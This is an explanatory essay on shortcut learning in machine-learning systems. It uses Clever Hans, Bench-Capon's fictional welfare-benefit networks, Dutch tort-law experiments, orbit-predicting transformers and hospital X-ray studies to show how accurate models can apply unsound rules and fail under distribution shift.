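# Right for the wrong reasons: why correct machine decisions may still need a human explanation

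## What does it mean to be right for the wrong reasons?

A person, animal or machine is right for the wrong reasons when it gives the correct answer because of something that should have no bearing on the question. This matters for automated decisions because people usually judge automated systems by counting correct answers, without considering the reasons behind them. The standard example is about a horse and predates computers.

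Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin. By 1904 Hans seemed able to add, multiply, read, spell and name musical notes, giving most of his answers by tapping a hoof. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which counted against trickery, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported finding no deliberate signals. Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist, ran the decisive experiments that autumn and published them in German in 1907. The English translation is Pfungst (1911), *Clever Hans*.

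Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. He alternated trials in which only the horse could see the number on a card with trials in which the questioner knew it too. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of the 49 where nobody did. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31.

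Pfungst next tested what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. Smaller blinders had misled earlier observers, probably because Hans could see past the edge. Pfungst then found the cue by watching the questioners. After asking, they leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected count, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could produce the effect on purpose. When he asked for three plus four and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered fourteen.

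Hans followed a rule about head movements, which produced correct answers as long as someone who knew the answer stood close by. When that person was more than four and a half metres away, Hans got nothing right. More ordinary demonstrations would not have exposed this, because the right number and the head movement occurred together in every one. Pfungst had to design trials that separated them.

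Writers on machine learning often tell a second story, which deserves less trust. In it, the US Army trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers) to find tanks in photographs. The network seemed to work well until someone noticed that the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992. They disagree about whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, and about whether the network had detected the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed. No primary source has turned up. The 1992 text, which a separate search in *Detecting Tanks* also found, uses the word "legend". There was a real tank-recognition project in the early 1960s, but its published account mentions no such failure, and its image processing removed overall brightness.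 The failure probably never happened. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, calls the details shaky and keeps the story as a teaching aid.

Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, cite two better-documented cases. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag common in horse photographs. Another told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, though researchers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would spot the fault.

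### How a model gets its rule

Every automated system applies a decision rule, meaning the mapping from inputs to outputs that it in fact follows, whether or not anyone can state it. In simple systems the rule is visible. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give a credit-scoring formula:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

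The bank refuses the loan if the score exceeds a threshold. The three weights and the threshold are the parameters, the numbers that determine how the rule behaves.

A person can choose such numbers by hand, but in machine learning a procedure finds them from training data, here a file of past borrowers and whether each one repaid. The model starts with arbitrary weights and scores the borrowers. The procedure measures how far the scores are from what happened, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. A large neural network gets its parameters in much the same way, but it has far too many for anyone to work out what each one means. The procedure never receives information about why a borrower repaid, so it can settle on any weights that reproduce the outcomes.

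To check that a model has not merely memorised its examples, developers set some cases aside at random before training and test the model on those. Biecek and Samek place this test second from the bottom on a scale that runs from testing on the training data itself up to attack by someone with full access to the model. The next level up is testing on cases from a later period, another region or a different device. Biecek and Samek observe that models are seldom tested at the higher levels.

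In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. The original pictures could be sorted in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind, as a random split does, could not have shown which of these rules the network used.

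The link between corner and shape is a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation between an input feature and the right answer spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Which features are relevant depends on the task. The water behind a duck is irrelevant to classifying birds by anatomy but relevant to classifying them by habitat.

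A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues define it a little differently, as a rule that does well on standard tests and fails on data of another kind. Their definition makes failure part of the meaning. For cases in which the outcome is right, the definition by reliance works better, because it applies before anything has gone wrong. (Names for the phenomenon vary; the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) strings three of them together.)

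Failures tend to occur under distribution shift, when a model is used on cases that differ from those it was trained and tested on. A classifier that detects cows by the grass under them misses a cow on a beach. A pneumonia detector that had learned to detect hospital markers on chest X-rays did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

### Rule and outcome

A sound rule is based on the considerations that ought to settle the question, such as the conditions in a statute or the signs of a disease. Sound and unsound rules can each give the right or wrong outcome in a particular case, so there are four combinations. In a shop that may not sell alcohol to anyone under 18, for example, one cashier might check the date of birth on an identity card, while another sells only to customers with beards.

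| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound rule (date of birth)** | The cashier reads a 16-year-old's card and refuses the sale. | The cashier sells to a 16-year-old who shows a well-forged card. |
| **Unsound rule (beard)** | The cashier refuses a 16-year-old because he has no beard. | The cashier refuses a clean-shaven man of 30. |

Suppose the owner audits the shop using a list of each customer's true age and the cashier's decision. Both cells in the "right outcome" column produce the same entry, "aged 16, refused". A longer list helps only if it includes a customer whom the two cashiers would treat differently. In general, a test can distinguish a sound rule from an unsound one only on a case where the two rules give different answers. In a neighbourhood where nearly every adult customer wears a beard and no teenager does, the second cashier will have an excellent record.

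The audit can also mislead in the other direction, because it counts the forged card as an error against the cashier who was doing the job properly.

### Wrong numbers and missing data

A rule can consider the right factors and still be unsound because a parameter is wrong. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse any applicant whose score exceeds 0.5, but someone enters the threshold as 0.6. Tajouri and colleagues describe an applicant whose score starts at 0.4, rises by 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, and falls by 0.1 for a stable job, giving 0.8. The bank refuses this person under either threshold. The mistake changes the decision only for applicants who score above 0.5 and no higher than 0.6, so if few of them apply, it can go unnoticed for a long time.

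Training data can also be incomplete. Some cases may be missing, such as cows on beaches or clean-shaven adults. A gap like this let neural networks trained on an invented welfare benefit score highly with a faulty rule. A whole variable may also be missing. If a camera at the till records faces but never identity cards, the model has to rely on facial features that correlate with age, because collecting more faces won't provide dates of birth.

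A dataset can be representative and still incomplete. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations introduced by sampling from those already present in the world. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the pictures were collected carelessly, and more careful collection would fix the problem. But waterbirds do spend most of their time near water, so even a perfectly faithful sample would usually show them there and would have too few of the pictures that expose a rule based on the background. Geirhos and colleagues similarly observe that even very large datasets usually contain plenty of shortcut opportunities.

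In a trained model the two sources are hard to separate, since a gap in the data leads to badly set weights. The difference is mostly that an official can look up a threshold and correct it, while nobody can look up the weight for "grass" in a large image network. Complete data don't guarantee a sound rule either, because a model may rely on a spurious feature that is easier to learn, even when the relevant one is available.

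### Two cases that look similar

A model's reason may be unfamiliar and still be good. For example, a system might detect a disease from a faint texture in scans that no radiologist has described. The rule is sound if the disease produces the texture, but it is a shortcut if one hospital's scanner does. Someone who learns only that the model relies on texture cannot tell which. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medicine people may want something better than the human rule. They also advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results equally well, which seems the right default. Scans from other machines would be good evidence either way, though a signal that holds up on one new scanner might still fail on the next.

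The other lookalike is a sound model with a bad explanation. Many explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. One such method, LIME, takes a single applicant, queries the model about slightly altered versions of that person, and fits a simple formula to the answers. Tajouri and colleagues give the example formula 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age. An applicant who reads this might conclude that the bank penalises age. But the formula describes a stand-in model fitted around one applicant, and may not match the overall logic of the original. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model relied on. An unfaithful explanation can make a sound model look bad, and can just as easily hide the flaws in a bad one.

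A language model's written reasoning can also contain an error that its conclusion doesn't depend on. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classified 24 correct answers whose written reasoning contained an error. In 22 of them, the error was in a side remark or an exploratory passage, the model corrected it, or the conclusion held despite it. Only two lacked a valid argument. Correct answers can have serious flaws in their reasoning, but the rate is low. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models marked one model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and found 0.17 fatal defects per correct solution, compared with 2.31 per wrong one.

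### Explaining and justifying

Someone who asks "Why did the system decide this?" may want an explanation or a justification. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how the system arrived at its prediction, from a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. An explanation may cover the whole model or a single output. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system actually made it. Tajouri and colleagues ask for a more social kind of reason, one meant to make the decision acceptable to the person it affects. Showing that the prediction is accurate may not be enough for this, since a rejected applicant may accept its accuracy and still object to the bank's acting on it.

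When Hans tapped seven for three plus four, the explanation was a movement of the questioner's head, and the justification was that three and four make seven. Both were true, but neither could replace the other. Similarly, anyone who reads the 16-year-old's card can justify the second cashier's decision to turn him away. But that justification is no reason to trust the cashier with the next customer, because it rests on a date of birth that the cashier never looked at.

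## How can a system be 99% accurate and still apply the wrong rule?

With most trained systems, nobody can write down the correct rule precisely enough to compare it with the one the system applies. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, got round this by inventing a welfare benefit. He wrote the conditions himself, generated applicants by computer, and trained small neural networks on the resulting decisions. The benefit covers pensioners' expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital, and an applicant must meet all six conditions:

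1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

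The sixth condition would make strange policy, but it is a hard test for a network because neither the distance nor the type of patient predicts anything without the other. The decision depends only on twelve facts about each applicant. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant numbers to see whether they would interfere, and they made little difference.

Bench-Capon trained three networks on 2,400 applicants. They had one, two and three hidden layers, which are layers of units between the input and the output. On 2,000 new applicants from the same generator, they made the right decision in 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of cases. He then created applicants aged 0 to 100 who met the five conditions other than age. The networks with one and two hidden layers granted the benefit at almost any age, even to small children. The network with three took some account of age and sex, but its age thresholds were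 far too low, and those for men and women were fifteen years apart instead of five. All three networks treated the distance condition as if every applicant met it.

### Two kinds of refused applicant

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They compared two kinds of data from the 1993 study, which they call type A and type B. In both, half the applicants qualify, and for each condition, one sixth of the refused applicants are generated to fail it.

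In type A, the generator fills in the rest of a refused applicant's details at random, so a man who is too young at 40 will probably also have too much capital or too few contributions. In type B, he meets the other five conditions, so his age is the only reason to refuse him.

Steging and colleagues also built two dedicated test sets, each of which a system can answer correctly only if it has learned one particular condition. In the age set, 40,000 applicants vary in age and sex but meet every other condition. The distance set does the same for distance and type of patient. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer. The deeper networks mostly did about as well or somewhat worse.

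| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 type B cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 type B cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The network in the first row scored 99% on the ordinary test but did about as well as a coin toss on the two dedicated sets. It scored almost exactly 50% on the distance set, which is what paying the benefit to everyone would score.

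### Where the 99% comes from

Bench-Capon worked out how a network could be so accurate while ignoring two conditions. Take 1,200 refused applicants of type A, 200 of them designed to fail each condition, and suppose that each of the other conditions fails half the time. A network that checks only whether the applicant is the patient's spouse will correctly refuse the 200 designed to fail that condition and half of the other 1,000, who happen not to be spouses either, for a total of 700. With two conditions it correctly refuses 1,000, with three 1,125, and with four 1,175. It never refuses anyone who qualifies, because it treats the conditions it hasn't learned as met. A network that has learned four conditions therefore makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 98.95%.

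This estimate is probably too low for the replication's data. If every other condition failed half the time, refused applicants would fail 3.5 conditions on average, but Steging and colleagues report 4.1. Random applicants meet the contributions condition only 6 times in 32 and the capital condition about 3 times in 10. An applicant designed to fail on age or distance therefore has about a 1.4% chance (0.19 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) of meeting the other four conditions. Such applicants make up a sixth of all cases, so a network that ignored age and distance could still score about 99.8%. In a type A test set of 2,400, the four-condition rule and the full rule would give different results for only five or six people.

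With Type B data, ignoring conditions lowers the score. A network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would still approve every applicant who qualifies, which is half of the test set. It would correctly refuse four in every six of the rest. Its score would be 50% plus 33.3%, or 83.3%.

The networks trained on 2,400 type A cases scored only 71% to 73% on type B. They had probably not fully learned the other four conditions either, and the ordinary test did not reveal that. With 50,000 training cases, the scores rose to 81% to 83.5%, close to the calculated figure. The match is partly luck, because those networks scored 60% to 67% on the dedicated sets, so they had learned something about age and distance and must have been making some mistakes elsewhere.

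One might suspect that such small networks can't represent conditions like these at all. The last row of the table rules that out, because a network of the same size learned both conditions well from type B data. Steging and colleagues also tried a reduced version of the benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant numbers. There, even networks trained on type A data scored about 98% or more on both dedicated sets. The failure came from the combination of six conditions with data in which refused applicants usually failed several of them. (Why learning tends to settle on the easier rule in such cases is a more general question.)

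The ordinary test can also rank systems in the wrong order. On type A cases, the networks trained on type B data scored about three points lower than those trained on type A data when the training set was small, and a fraction of a point lower when it was large. A developer who could test only on type A cases would have chosen the network with the less sound rule.

Bench-Capon saw a case for expecting real applicants to look more like type B than type A. People tend to claim a benefit only when they have some chance of getting it, so those who fail would do so narrowly. But that assumes claimants understand the conditions, and he didn't regard the argument as conclusive. He also reports that blurring the sharp thresholds gave broadly the same results, which is some reassurance that the effect doesn't depend on unusually clear-cut rules.

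### A threshold fifteen years too low

Training on type B data in 1993 produced a network with a different fault, which was that it used the right factors with the wrong thresholds. Two of the three networks learned successfully from these data and scored at least 99% on type A cases and about 98% on type B. But when Bench-Capon plotted the output against age, he found that women began to qualify at about 45 and men at about 50. The five-year gap between the sexes was correct, but both thresholds were fifteen years too low. For out-patients, the distance threshold was nearer 40 miles than the correct 50.

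A network can set the age thresholds fifteen years too low and still be 98% accurate, because the error changes the decision only for women aged 45 to 59 and men aged 50 to 64 who meet every other condition. In type B data, a twelfth of cases fail only the age condition. If ages are evenly spread, about a quarter of those fall in the affected age ranges, so the wrong thresholds would change about 2% of decisions. In type A data they would change hardly any, because most people in those age ranges fail some other condition and the network refuses them anyway.

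The number 45 was a joint effect of many weights and, unlike the bank's mistyped threshold, did not appear anywhere in the network. It became visible only when Bench-Capon varied age and kept everything else fixed. He doesn't explain why the error was fifteen years. When Steging and colleagues trained on 50,000 type B cases, they found the thresholds in the right places, at 60 and 65. A shortage of examples near the boundary may have caused the earlier error, though the software had also changed.

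### Missing cases in Dutch tort law

The welfare benefit is fictional, so Steging and colleagues also tried a real law, the two articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, gives the text. The person must have caused the damage by an unlawful act, and the rule that the act broke must exist to prevent damage of that kind. The act must also be imputable to the person, meaning that it results from their fault or from something for which law or common opinion makes them answerable. The researchers reduced these conditions to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 cases. There is a duty to repair in 112 of them.

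Networks trained on every possible case learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly. The researchers then trained the same networks on only 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. The networks still scored between 98% and 99% accuracy on an ordinary test set, and between 97% and 98% on all 1,024 possible cases.

The dedicated set for imputability contains 128 cases that meet every other condition for a duty to repair. The act is imputable in 112 of them and not in the other 16. Always answering "yes" would score 87.5%, and the networks scored between 91% and 94%. The network with three hidden layers made mistakes only on the 16 non-imputable cases, so its accuracy means it got about 11 of them wrong, or 68%. Yet *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* elsewhere gives the same network's error rate on those cases as 87.5%, and the two figures can't both be right. If the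 other two networks also made mistakes only on those 16 cases, their accuracy scores imply error rates of about 70% for the one with one hidden layer and 45% for the one with two. The conclusion that the networks "largely ignored" imputability is fair for the networks with one and three hidden layers but too strong for the one with two.

A network that ignored imputability completely but got everything else right would still score 98.4% on the full list, because it would be wrong in only 16 of the 1,024 cases. The smaller training set would also have contained only about four of those 16 cases, so the networks had few examples from which to learn that imputability matters.

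### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turned these experiments into a method with three steps:

1. Measure the system's ordinary accuracy, and go on only if it is high enough.
2. Ask people who know the field to design a test set for each condition that matters, in which that condition alone determines the answer.
3. Run the system on those sets and compare its outputs with the correct ones, looking at where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

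Programmers do something similar when they test each component of a program separately. The method doesn't require access to the system's internals, so it works for any kind of model.

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij added a fourth step, which is to retrain the system on data designed to correct the faults that the tests found. They tried it on artificial court cases about the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had set out the law as five issues that depend on 32 yes-or-no facts, and all five issues must be present for a violation.

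The original networks scored 99.5 out of 100 on ordinary cases but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. The researchers then changed the training data so that cases without a violation lacked only one issue each, as in type B. Scores on those two issues rose to 98.3 and 99.1, and the ordinary score also rose slightly. The benefit was greatest with small training sets, which are common in law. When the researchers flipped facts at random in the training cases, the redesigned data still tended to give better results on the dedicated tests until about 40% of the facts were wrong.

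The method has a serious limit, which Bench-Capon had already identified. Whoever writes the test must first know the correct rule, or at least suspect which condition is missing. His networks had found four of the six conditions, and nothing in their performance suggested that there were two more. Inspecting the networks didn't help much either. In one of his analyses, two of the irrelevant numbers ranked above the applicant's sex in apparent influence. The repair has the same limit, because a person who doesn't know the conditions can't tell whether their training data resemble type A or type B, and can't generate applicants who fail exactly one condition.

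This is awkward, because machine learning is most attractive where nobody can state the rule. If the rule is fully known, as with the pensioner's benefit, an ordinary program could apply it without training. The method seems most useful when experts can name some of the considerations that must matter but can't say how to combine them all. For example, a pension official may be unable to write down a complete policy but still be certain that a child shouldn't receive a pensioner's benefit.

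Explanation tools are meant to show the rule a system applies without anyone having to guess it first. Steging, Schomaker and Verheij, in *The XAI Paradox* (XAI stands for explainable AI), argue that if a system's reasoning is unsound, an explanation of it will be unsound too. This conflates describing the reasoning inaccurately with accurately describing bad reasoning. A faithful explanation of the 1993 networks would show that age made no difference. That would be a poor reason to give an applicant, but it is what an auditor needs to know, provided the auditor knows that age should matter. Someone who didn't know might accept it as a description of the law. The tools' explanations may also be unfaithful. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, found that two popular tools could show which features affected the decision but could not fully expose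 an unsound rule.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Physics offers a larger example in which the underlying rule is known. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

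F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also describes things that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in a sequence. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means the predictions fit the data exactly).

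The researchers then trained the model further on a new task, giving it a small number of correct force values and having it predict the rest. If it already represented masses and distances in a usable form, a few examples should have been enough. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model's predictions were poor.

In a larger test on thousands of simulated solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's force predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One used the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and left out distance. As a check, the researchers gave a very simple prediction method the same examples, along with the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search then recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five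 samples, so the task was feasible for a system with the right information.

In a broader test that didn't rely on force alone, the researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and retrained the model on each. The retrained model often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it had learned rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks. They also gave three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a few force values from five solar systems and asked for the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the test was small, and the models weren't told that the numbers were forces.

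Fitting an ellipse to a planet's orbit may not be a wrong rule in the same sense as a benefit rule that omits age. It is a sound way to predict where the planet will be next week. The problem arises when someone takes accurate predictions as evidence that the model has learned mechanics and uses it for something else. The orbit study is good evidence against that inference, but weaker evidence that the model's rule was wrong for its original task.

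*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the original model's failure to design choices, so the study does not show that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates and added a little noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only the two most recent positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

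Such readings show that the information is present in the network, but don't prove that the network uses it. The network with the longer history, which resembled Kepler, predicted future positions more accurately than the one that resembled Newton, so anyone choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues tried a limit of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two.

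## Why does a wrong rule pass its tests, and when does it fail?

Training is a search for the parameters that give the lowest average error on the training data. For n examples, the procedure looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input of example i, yᵢ is its correct answer, and f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer. The loss L measures how far apart the two answers are. If a sound rule and a shortcut have the same average loss, the formula does not favor the sound one. If the shortcut's loss is lower, the shortcut is the better solution by this formula.

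The search also tends to favour whatever reduces the error early. In a common form of training, each example changes the weights in proportion to its remaining error. Once a rule gives correct, confident answers on most examples, those examples barely change the weights, and only the exceptions can still change them much. This probably happened to the welfare-benefit networks, which had very few informative cases left once they had learned four of the six conditions.

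### A shortcut that wins at one hospital

Suppose a network learns to detect a disease from X-rays at a hospital where half the patients have it. A genuine sign in the lungs matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases at every hospital. A small marker on the film matches it in 95% of cases at this hospital, because technicians mostly use that marker on the ward for the sickest patients. At other hospitals the marker matches the diagnosis in 50% of cases, no better than chance. If the errors of the sign and the marker are independent, 1,000 patients divide up as follows.

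| | Training hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and marker both correct | 855 | 450 |
| Only the marker correct | 95 | 50 |
| Only the sign correct | 45 | 450 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 50 |

At the training hospital, a rule based on the marker gets 950 patients right and a rule based on the sign gets 900, so training favours the marker rule.

A network can also use both, and one might hope that the sign would then protect it. The best way to combine them is to add up their weights, each of which is the logarithm of the odds that the feature is correct:

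- sign: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20
- marker: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

Each feature raises or lowers the total by its weight. The marker's weight (2.94) is larger than the sign's (2.20), so the network's answer matches the marker whenever the two disagree. Its yes-or-no answers are therefore always the same as the marker rule's, and the sign affects only its confidence.

Developers then test the network on new patients from the same hospital, and it gets about 95% right, which is an accurate estimate of how it will do there. A developer who compared it with a network that used only the sign would choose the one that follows the marker. Testing on new patients can show that a network has memorised its examples, but it can't show that this one relies on the marker, because the new patients have the same markers.

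At another hospital, the network gets 500 of 1,000 patients right, while using the sign alone would still get 900 right. The network's confidence is also misleading. It is 99.4% confident and right 90% of the time when the sign and marker agree, but 68% confident and right only 10% of the time when they disagree.

### Equal scores, different rules

In this example the shortcut has the better score. If the marker had agreed with the diagnosis in 90% of cases, the two rules would have had the same test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

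*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with fifty image classifiers. They had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. All fifty were about equally accurate on the standard test. On some sets of pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded pictures, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test. A model that did well on one kind of damage did not necessarily do well on another.

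The researchers found similar variation in medical systems. Networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina varied more on images from a new type of camera than the standard test suggested. Networks for skin conditions had stable overall accuracy but varied across skin types. In models that predict acute kidney injury from health records, training did not determine how much a model relied on the patient's physiology and how much on signals from the hospital's operations.

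This variation means that a good test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a hospital retrains its system on the same data, the new version may score the same but apply a different rule. The variation does not prove that any particular model used a shortcut, since blur might affect two models differently even if they use the same features.

### What can change after the test

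Distribution shift has three standard forms.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | A hospital buys a new scanner. |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, P(y) | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter. |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input, P(y given x) | A hospital starts to diagnose by laboratory test instead of by what the X-ray shows. |

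Real changes often combine them. The move to another hospital in the example is formally a concept shift, because an X-ray with the same sign and the same marker now implies a different probability of disease. But only the marker's link to disease has changed, so a rule based on the sign would work as well as before.

A sound rule can also fail when the data change. A new scanner may blur the sign of disease, or the hospital may start to count patients with normal-looking lungs as ill. So a fall in accuracy is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but doesn't prove one. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from one institution. Its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution, whose data came from a period that overlapped with the first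 and ended eleven months later. The drop alone does not show whether the patients, the equipment, the disease or the network's rule was responsible.

Those figures are AUCs, the measure that most medical studies use. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network that combined the sign and the marker would have an AUC of 0.99 at the training hospital and 0.70 elsewhere. It would stay above chance because the sign still affects its scores, even though it never changes the yes-or-no answers. A model that relies heavily on a shortcut can therefore still have an AUC well above chance at a new hospital.

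### Pneumonia, hip fractures and COVID-19

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai in New York had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

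The network's score of 0.931 on the pooled test was misleading. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH, so a model could raise its pooled score a lot by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital, without using the X-ray, scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images from the two systems. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but in a sample of NIH images, nearly three-quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital.

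To test whether unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
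| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did equally well on data from its training hospitals and from Indiana when pneumonia was equally common at each training hospital. When the rates differed, so that the hospital helped predict the diagnosis, the network's score rose on data from the training hospitals but not on the Indiana data. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so it is uncertain whether the networks trained on unequal rates did worse there than the one trained on equal rates. It is better established that they did worse in Indiana than at the training hospitals, and this is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers controlled the pneumonia rates.

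Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts within a single hospital system. Their model detected hip fractures on Mount Sinai X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The same image features identified the scanner model perfectly, and scanners differed in how many fracture patients they served. The researchers then chose patients without fractures who increasingly resembled those with fractures:

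- With a random choice, the AUC was 0.77.
- With age and sex matched, it was 0.76.
- With body mass index, pain and recent falls matched as well, it was 0.67.
- With hospital variables such as the scanner and the urgency of the order also matched, it was 0.52, or about chance.

This model had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures themselves, but its design made that likely. The researchers took features from a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced each X-ray to ten numbers, and for eight of the ten, the scanner was the best predictor of the value. They repeated the matching test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model had learned from about twice as many X-rays, with a higher proportion of fractures, and used much higher-resolution images of the hip joint. The test was less demanding because the Australian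 data had fewer variables available for matching, but with an AUC of 0.99, the model can have relied only slightly on the variables that were matched.

COVID-19 produced an extreme case. Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks this way, taking positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from NIH. By their measure, the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

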